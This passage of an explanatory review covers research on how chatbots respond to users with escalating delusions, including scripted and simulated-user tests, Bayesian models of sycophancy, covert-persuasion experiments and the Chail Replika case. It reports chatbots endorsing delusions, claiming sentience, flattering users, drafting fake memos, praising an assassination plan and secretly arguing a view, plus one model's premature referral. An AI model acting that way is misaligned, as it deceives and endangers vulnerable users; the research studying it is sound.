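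Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) used a slower script in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* and got a different ranking. They sent 15 models one message a day for 30 days. The scripted user starts as a stressed remote worker asking a reasonable question about online tracking. By day 10 he asks whether people like him are being specifically targeted in a coordinated effort to alter their thoughts, and by day 13 he suspects his family is unknowingly repeating planted messages. Four trained psychology students judged when each model's replies began to treat his suspicions as a possible mental health problem.

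Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 reached that point on days 5 and 6, and soon advised the user to take a break from chatbots and see a professional. The two versions of GPT-5.1 reached it on days 7 and 14, but neither settled into this view until about the fourth week. They never suggested stepping away from the chatbot, even though it had become part of the user's delusion. Six other models, including GPT-4o, took at least 21 days. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models (Pro and Flash) never reached it. As the user deteriorated, these four explained less about technology and offered more emotional support and more interpretations of his state of mind.

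Claude Haiku 4.5, the quickest model to recommend professional help, also worried the researchers. On day 3, when the user had mentioned one bad night, it recommended that he stop the conversation and get that help. Sterna and colleagues call this premature because the chatbot had hardly begun to help him examine his fears. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid alarming anyone might switch to a different one.

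Claude Sonnet 4 therefore had the best score in one scripted test and was among the worst in another. The tests measured different things, since a model can avoid endorsing a delusion without recognising an illness. The kind of user also matters. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua reports that the same model did well with his simulated users and badly in Spiral-Bench, an automated test with a curious, overeager user who gradually starts ranting. A good score with one simulated user is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user with a different personality.

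Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested the effect of conversation length more directly. They wrote a conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation, and compared chatbots' replies to the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest of the five models, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. The technology site Slashdot quotes a reply to the user from Grok 4.1 Fast that included the words "slipping is the point".

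### Recognising distress without acting on it

A fixed script of user messages stays the same even if the chatbot's reply should have changed the user's mind. Other researchers have a second language model play the user, so each message responds to the chatbot's last reply.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran 4,200 conversations of this kind, each with 16 turns. They wrote 30 user profiles based on features of 40 reported cases, and ran each profile in two versions. In both versions, the user became increasingly distressed and finally spoke of self-harm, suicide or hurting someone. The user also had a delusion in one version, such as a belief that the chatbot was a god. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the delusion from the effect of the distress.

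When the user had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

The delusion also made the smaller models less likely to suggest help. During the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B recommended some kind of support at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. The models still recognised the user's distress almost equally well in both versions when the researchers asked them to assess it before replying. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B responded to self-harm with a safety warning when the user was only distressed, but called the self-harm meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

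Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a chatbot accepts adds to a "narrative debt". The widow's chatbot would have built up such a debt by the time she asked about the house, because each reply that assumed her husband was present made his presence more awkward to question. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer suggestions of help (a correlation of −0.44), while in other conversations they went with slightly more (0.26). Emotional validation did not show this contrast, which suggests that the harm comes from accepting the user's story rather than from responding to their feelings.

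The correlation doesn't prove that the debt caused the model to leave out suggestions of help, since a poorly trained model might both accept premises and fail to suggest help. The idea also doesn't easily explain why varying how quickly the user's distress grew made no detectable difference to the average outcome. But all the conversations had 16 turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who has been talking to a chatbot for months.

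### The product and the model behind it

Most researchers reach a model through its API, which lets their own software send it messages. Ordinary users open an app or website, where the developer may add standing instructions, safety filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared these two kinds of access for GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, whose openings involved conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis or homemade science. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply.

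GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5, by contrast, did slightly worse on the website. Tests through an API may therefore make a product look more dangerous or safer than it is.

On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. This behaviour included sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, making conversations more emotionally intense and giving harmful advice. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial to go with it. GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply, and it flattered users more often than it challenged them.

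The two models referred people to outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, even as the user's ideas grew stranger. GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. An average over the whole conversation would not show this difference, which matters for someone whose condition worsens as they talk.

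These results may not last. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from October 2025 with Spiral-Bench results from that August. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but under the same name in October it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful.

The simulated user could also be implausible. In one conversation it said it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout. A real patient would probably not have kept typing, but GPT-5 had no way to detect that there was no ambulance.

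### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs instead of invented users. The logs came from 18 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, for example by encouraging delusions. The researchers selected passages of up to 20 messages, each chosen because it clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to have feelings. This produced 677 conversation histories, with some passages reused for different behaviours.

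The researchers gave a newer model the real conversation up to each user message and had it write its own reply. GPT-5.1 scored each reply using definitions and cut-offs that had matched human judgements about 78% of the time in earlier work. The researchers then discarded the reply, so the next test continued from the original chatbot's reply instead.

The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of the behaviours.

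| Behaviour | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 81.1 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8 | 50.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

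Every newer model looks better in the first column than it should. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. They had picked passages in which the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model would usually be better. The original products may also have had memory or other instructions that the replay lacked. Comparing the newer models with the rerun of GPT-4o is therefore fairer.

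GPT-5.4 improved greatly against that standard, but progress has not been steady. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bigger models were not always safer. When a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, the full GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel "what it means to be the one who is reset", while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

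Role-play explains some of the remaining failures. Qwen3.5-397B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or metaphor. In one case, the reasoning included a caveat that the model should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but added that within the story it was alive through the user's love. The user, who was planning to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", received only a love letter without the caveat.

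*DelusionEval* also provides some of the best evidence that a conversation's length itself affects the chatbot's replies. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an extra 350 messages from the real conversation before each passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of those replies may not have needed a warning, if the chatbot had given one shortly before, but that would not obviously explain the increase.

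To check whether the model was simply copying bad replies from the longer history, the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic and friendly ones by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

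The newest models in these tests, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before June 2026. Later models may have lower rates, but results so far have been uneven, which is a reason to test each one. GPT-5.1, which did the scoring for *DelusionEval*, is also from the same family as the models that scored best. Eighteen people are too few to represent everyone who has been through a delusional spiral.

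Replaying a conversation with a newer chatbot also can't show how the user would have reacted to it, because the user's messages in the transcript were replies to the original chatbot. The newer chatbot might have kept the conversation from going as far as it did, or its first firm objection might have sent the user to a rival product.

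## How agreement can turn a suspicion into a conviction

The user changes over a long conversation too. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour has moved the bins again, and wonders half-jokingly whether it means something. The chatbot replies that patterns can be worth noticing. He asks what the neighbour might be trying to tell him, and it suggests a few possibilities. By the end of the week he is sending lists of dates and times, and the chatbot is helping him sort them into a code.

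Each time the user voices a belief, the chatbot supports it, and his next message is more confident. He makes the easy mistake of counting the chatbot's support as separate evidence that he is right, when the chatbot supported the idea because he had suggested it.

### A mathematical model of the loop

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modeled this loop mathematically to see whether it could mislead even someone who reasons well. Their simulated user is an "ideal Bayesian", who adjusts her confidence after each new piece of information exactly as probability theory prescribes.

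The model concerns a single yes-or-no fact, H. In one of the paper's examples, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth is H = 1, but the user doesn't know this and starts out 50% confident in each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
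2. The chatbot draws two pieces of information from the world, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Because vaccines are in fact safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming.
3. The chatbot tells her about one headline. With probability π, it chooses the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately.
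4. The user updates her confidence using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The probability π is the chatbot's sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues tested a fabricating chatbot, which can invent a headline to please the user, and a truthful one, which can only choose among real headlines. Neither is designed to convince her that vaccines are dangerous. If she says in the next round that they are safe, a sycophantic reply will support that instead.

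The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

### From 50% to 99%

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds. The user's new odds that vaccines are dangerous are her old odds multiplied by a ratio, which compares how likely the headline would be if vaccines were dangerous with how likely it would be if they were safe:

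new odds = old odds × P(headline | dangerous) / P(headline | safe)

An alarming headline has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. A reassuring headline divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the user starts at even odds and sees one more alarming headline than reassuring ones, she becomes 60% confident in the falsehood that vaccines are dangerous. A difference of three makes her 77% confident, and a difference of twelve makes her just over 99% confident.

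The chatbot affects how quickly she could get there. The rest of this calculation uses the paper's parameters but is not among its reported results. If a truthful chatbot is always sycophantic (π = 1) and she has just said that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both headlines are reassuring, a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. She therefore hears support for her false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears an alarming headline only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

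If q is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is:

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At 50% confidence this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so at first the sycophancy does no harm on average. But the chance rises with her confidence, q, and passes 50% when q exceeds 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. Above that tipping point, the average reply takes her further from the truth. Seeing three more alarming headlines than reassuring ones is enough to take her past it, and that could easily happen by luck.

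With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of these users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% of users with an impartial chatbot. The tipping point also depends on how often the chatbot is sycophantic and whether it can invent things:

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Tipping point, fabricating chatbot | Tipping point, truthful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | None |
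| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

"None" means that the average reply leads towards the truth however confident the user is in the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that real models have a sycophancy rate of roughly 50% to 70%, based on a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. But Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models in the same study switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user disagreed in only 14.7% of cases. The rate could be very different when a user voices a suspicion about a neighbour's bins.

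### What the simulations found

The first simulated users were naive, meaning that they reasoned correctly from each headline but assumed the chatbot was impartial. With a fabricating chatbot, the share of users who spiralled rose from almost none at a sycophancy rate of 0 to half at a rate of 1. At that rate, the replies contain no information about vaccines, so users are as likely to become convinced of the falsehood as of the truth.

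False information alone doesn't explain this. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users too, but at every rate above 0 it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. A random falsehood is as likely to contradict the user's current opinion as to support it, so the errors don't build on one another.

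Making the chatbot truthful reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Spirals increased detectably even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, where there is no tipping point. This is probably because a user who has had an unlucky run of alarming headlines sees fewer reassuring ones afterwards, so she recovers more slowly.

The researchers then simulated informed users, who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. These users had to work out the sycophancy rate and the facts about vaccines at the same time. Knowing about sycophancy cut the share who spiralled to around 1% or less, but some sycophantic chatbots still misled more users than an impartial one did.

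For informed users, the fabricating chatbot was most dangerous when it was moderately sycophantic. If a chatbot flatters a user every time, she soon notices that it agrees with whatever she says. An impartial chatbot would agree ten times in a row less than 1% of the time, so after ten agreements she has good reason to discount its replies. She stays unsure about vaccines but isn't deluded. A moderately sycophantic chatbot gives enough honest replies that she partly trusts it, which makes its flattery more persuasive. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, and became less common from 60% upwards.

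The truthful chatbot, by contrast, kept causing more spirals as its sycophancy rate rose, and it misled informed users more than the fabricating one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer signs for the user to detect. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Even at full sycophancy, a truthful chatbot fails to support the user's false view 36% of the time, so it looks more impartial than it is.

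They compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. Suspicion doesn't always protect real users either. Some users in the reported cases carried on after they began to suspect flattery.

### Selective examples in an experiment with people

Batista and Griffiths analysed a similar loop and then tested it on people. In their model, the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the user's idea were correct. Each user becomes more confident in whichever idea she voiced, but average confidence in each idea across many users doesn't change, so the group learns nothing. Chandra and colleagues' fully sycophantic, fabricating chatbot produces the same pattern, since half its users end up convinced of the truth and half of the falsehood.

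In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the true rule, while 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule and so shows that the guess is wrong.

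| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

When GPT-5.1 chose its own examples, it had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version, instructed to make participants feel intelligent and correct, did no worse, and 11.8% of its participants found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore have mattered more than praise.

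The confirming sequences were all correct examples of the rule, so this chatbot resembled the truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model. It made people surer of a wrong answer without giving them any false information. Search engines can have a milder version of this effect. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched for phrases such as "caffeine health risks", got matching answers, and did not realise that their wording had skewed the results.

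The effect in this experiment is still far from a delusion. The task took most people about five minutes, and nothing important depended on the answer. The usual wrong guess was also partly right. People who received random sequences were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming ones), which makes the groups harder to compare. But the experiment shows real people becoming more confident when a chatbot's examples fit their guesses.

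### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues' result comes from simulations, although The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* presents it as a formal proof. The simulations reduce belief to a yes-or-no question and idealise the user, so they can't show how often spirals happen in reality. The word "ideal" can also mislead, because the highest rates come from naive users, who calculate perfectly but wrongly trust the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues chose the model's parameters for convenience, and say that changing them alters the number of spirals but not the overall pattern.

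A more serious omission is that the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose she also hears one impartial piece of news from elsewhere for every chatbot reply, and gives it equal weight. With a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot, her tipping point then rises from 71% to 92%. With two outside pieces per reply, there is no tipping point. A chatbot that is fairly harmless to someone who talks to her sister every day could therefore become dangerous if she grew isolated.

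*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later model that includes outside evidence as well as the user's biases and liking for flattery. The model has two stable outcomes, one of them delusional, and strong enough outside evidence can move the user from the delusional outcome to the other.

The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't prefer any particular answer. A widow who wants her husband to be near may give more weight to a comforting reply than to a disappointing one. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this motivated reasoning contributes to the loop, and so does the tendency of some people with psychosis to become confident on very little evidence. In the model, this could mean that each supportive reply multiplies the odds by more than 1.5, so fewer would be needed to convince the user. The widow can also close the app when a reply disappoints her, whereas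 the simulated user always stays for the next round.

The model explains outlandish beliefs less well, because its user starts out 50% sure. Someone who gave an idea a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 more misleading items than accurate ones to become 99% sure of it, and at first would hardly ever voice it. The model is therefore better at explaining how an existing suspicion grows than how a strange one starts. People may come to strange suspicions in stages. Few would start out thinking it 50% likely that a neighbour is sending coded messages, but many might wonder whether he is annoyed with them, and each new belief can make the next seem less far-fetched.

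The simulated user also never becomes deluded in the psychiatric sense. At 99% confidence she still responds normally to evidence, and twelve reassuring headlines would return her to 50%. A person with a delusion would explain the headlines away. The model describes how agreement can make someone very confident, but something else must change before that person stops responding to evidence.

### When both sides escalate

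In Chandra and colleagues' model, only the user changes. The chatbot responds to her latest opinion and has no memory of earlier ones. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the user and the chatbot influence each other, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. In their account, the chatbot's support strengthens the user's belief, so she writes with more certainty. Her messages then enter the chatbot's context window and make its next replies more extreme too. When they refer to a chatbot's "belief", they mean only that it can write as if it were a character who holds one.

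They tested the idea with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The other played the chatbot in one of six styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

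Paranoia in the user's or the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message, even after the researchers accounted for how paranoid each had already been. The influence was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37).

The simulation is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can adapt to a user's paranoia. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the simulated user was also a language model and would tend to continue whatever story was in its context window. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the same model wrote both sides of the conversations and graded them. Dohnány and colleagues accept that we can infer little about human thinking from the simulation, and they call much of their proposal speculative.

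Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs, mostly through a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. They then estimated how strongly each side's earlier messages predicted delusional messages from itself and from the other side.

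A statistical model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the chat logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but lasted longer.

The largest influence over whole conversations was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would also endorse a delusion, while each of the other influences raised the odds by about 30% to 50%. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out this effect. If the user in their model says that vaccines are probably safe after all, a sycophantic chatbot immediately agrees with her. A real chatbot that has spent days describing a conspiracy might instead argue her out of her doubts. However, Dohnány and colleagues point out that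 chatbots also tend to give in too easily when challenged. Which tendency prevails may depend on how firmly the user objects.

The logs don't prove that the chatbot's delusional messages caused the user's. Several sleepless nights, for example, could make someone's messages more delusional for days, and those messages could draw more delusional replies. The labels are also imperfect. About a third of the user messages that the program marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. Everyone in the sample had already been through a severe episode, so the sample has no conversations in which a user voiced a strange idea, heard some agreement and lost interest.

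### When the chatbot disagrees

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a chatbot could change people's beliefs over several weeks. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some people to a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

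Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

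That last result fits poorly with a model in which every supporting item adds to the total. But it tests the model only weakly, because even the group with the most exposure averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The experiment is reassuring about chatbots that occasionally slip an opinion into a conversation about something else. It is much weaker evidence about delusional spirals, in which the user brings up the subject, often for hours a day, and the chatbot agrees. Velez and colleagues' chatbot opposed the user's view, so the loop could not start. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of this shift remained three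 weeks later. A covert slant therefore had more effect when people discussed the subject itself.

Opposition also had a drawback. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less inclined to keep using it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery, by contrast, made people trust a chatbot more and want to return to it.

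## How a chatbot comes to stand in for a second witness

In the belief-updating model, each chatbot reply is new information, and its effect depends only on what it says. Agreement can have a further effect when the chatbot seems like a person, because people decide what is real partly by whether others find it real too.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) writes that when she hears an annoying ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too. If they don't, it may be her tinnitus getting worse. If someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would start to doubt either her own eyes or whether the two of them could understand each other at all.

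A person could use a microphone to check the ringing, but no instrument can show whether a colleague's remark was an insult or whether a neighbour meant anything by moving the bins. Often the only way to check judgements like these is against what other people think.

### Notebooks, spouses and chatbots

Osler's argument starts from distributed cognition, a family of theories in which thinking can spread across a person and the tools or people they think with. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

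In Osler's view, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they rely on it, trust it, adapt it to themselves and keep it within reach. Otto's notebook would rank high on this scale, and a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days would rank low.

Other people can also be part of someone's thinking. When a long-married couple talk about an old holiday, each adds details the other had forgotten, and they rebuild the memory together. They also correct each other, and when they agree, both feel more certain of the memory. If they share a mistake, the conversation can leave them more certain of it than either would have been alone.

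Osler argues that a chatbot can act as both notebook and companion. She imagines a version of Otto who keeps his favourite places in a chatbot's memory. If the chatbot adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to the list, perhaps with a generated picture of him standing in it, he may come to remember a visit that never happened. Unlike a notebook, the chatbot also asks him questions and responds warmly to his answers. Osler calls it a "quasi-Other", something people experience as someone, whether or not they believe it is someone.

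Interviews with users support this description. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that most of the Replika users interviewed found their conversations "real" and "natural" at the time, but recognised on reflection that this was impossible. One man deeply attached to his Replika still called it a "make-believe" world. Some users felt morally responsible for their companions whether or not they thought the program had humanlike abilities. Knowing that a chatbot is a program evidently doesn't stop people from responding to it as if it were a person, though nothing suggests these users were deluded.

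A chatbot has far less independent information about a user's life than a spouse does. In one of Osler's examples, a user asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that she says her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats this as a difficult family situation and suggests talking to her mother, reading up on Swiss law or hiring a lawyer. A brother would have questioned whether the inheritance existed, because he knows the family.

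Osler argues that the chatbot takes the user's version of reality as the basis for the whole conversation. A second witness is valuable because she saw the events herself. A chatbot's agreement can feel like a witness's, although all its information about the events came from the user.

### The Chail case

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. ChatGPT was released nearly a year later. The case is unusually well documented because the judge in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) dated the main exchanges and weighed evidence from three psychiatrists.

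Chail planned to kill the Queen before he started talking to the chatbot. He told one psychiatrist that a family trip to Amritsar in 2018 had left him angry about the massacre there in 1919, when British troops killed Indian civilians. In early 2021 he decided to give his life a purpose by killing the Queen in revenge. He applied for several military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. Around April he began to believe that he was a Sith Lord, a Star Wars villain. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought a crossbow on 9 November. He was also isolated. His twin sister had left for university the year before, and his grandmother had died.

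Chail joined Replika on 2 December, and he and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. Hilliard's remarks and the messages published by the BBC show how the conversation developed:

- **5 December:** Chail said that he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him. The chatbot replied, "Absolutely I do."
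- **11 December:** He said that he would probably die achieving his purpose. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent this, and that his purpose was to live.
- **13 December:** He asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure. The chatbot said it didn't think so.
- **17 December:** He wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and, when he asked why, told him that he was "very well trained".
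- **22 December:** He asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could.
- **24 December:** He said that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail had moments of doubt. On 18 December he suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and the chatbot answered, "I'm a robot through and through." The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard agreed that Chail had sometimes tested reality in this way, but found that he did not accept the results. After his arrest, Chail said he thought the app could be an angel, and that Sarai was the same person as a female voice he had heard as a child.

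Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, his chatbot. His family thought he was going to train with the Royal Marines. He asked Sarai whether he was delusional, and a person who knew his plans might have given him a very different answer.

Shortly after eight on Christmas morning, a police officer found Chail in a private part of the castle grounds. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying the crossbow, loaded and with the safety catch off. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. He later told police that he had already changed his mind while hiding, because he remembered being told earlier that month that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words.

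Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, concluded that he had been psychotic. A third, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was a lonely and naive young man who could still tell that he was talking to an AI. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic no earlier than September and was psychotic by Christmas Day, but that he had first thought of killing the Queen before he was ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody and a further five on licence, and ordered that he stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed.

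### Did the chatbot help turn belief into action?

Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler, who gave schizophrenia its name, wrote that none of the patients who believed they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. Karl Jaspers described such patients as living in both the world of their psychosis and the ordinary world, and mostly acting according to the ordinary one.

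Chail did act, and Osler suggests, though she calls the idea speculative, that his chatbot, Sarai, may have made the difference. By approving of his beliefs and joining in, Sarai may have made them feel like part of a world he shared with someone. Osler adds that he could have taken the written messages as proof that someone else agreed.

The court record supports only a modest version of this claim. Chail had bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika, and had earlier looked for a gun on the dark web, so the chatbot can't explain why he started to act. Osler also writes that Sarai helped him refine the details of his plan, but the published messages contain much more approval than planning. The main exceptions are the reassurance about timing and a line in his journal that records Sarai saying his target would be at a castle.

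The chatbot, Sarai, could still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought his loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who did not think Chail was psychotic, also said its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail said being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

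Osler doesn't discuss his reason for stopping, though it complicates her account of the chatbot as a "willing co-conspirator". If his explanation is true, a single two-week-old reply from the chatbot helped end the attack. That fits her broader idea that Sarai's words carried the weight of a real person's, but it also means that this influence can work against a delusional plan.

### The pull for people who feel cut off

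Osler thinks chatbots may have a special appeal for people with psychosis. People with schizophrenia, especially, can feel that they live in a different world from everyone else, which can be very distressing. A man who hears messages in radio static may have learned that mentioning them makes his family go quiet. If a chatbot asks what the messages were about, he can feel that he shares a world with someone again.

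Lonely people, by contrast, feel shut out of a shared world they know well. A woman eating alone in a café knows that the people at the next table are real but doubts that any of them would want to talk to her. She too may find relief in a listener who takes an interest and won't reject her. Osler allows that this can do some good, by easing shame and loneliness or giving people room to explore their thoughts.

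The relief is riskier for the man with the radio, because he takes comfort in agreement about something that isn't there. The woman may only want company, but if the chatbot became her main company, she would also rely on it most to check her impressions of other people. Osler bases this part of her argument on earlier writing about the experience of schizophrenia and doesn't present evidence from patients about why they use chatbots.

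### Existential drift

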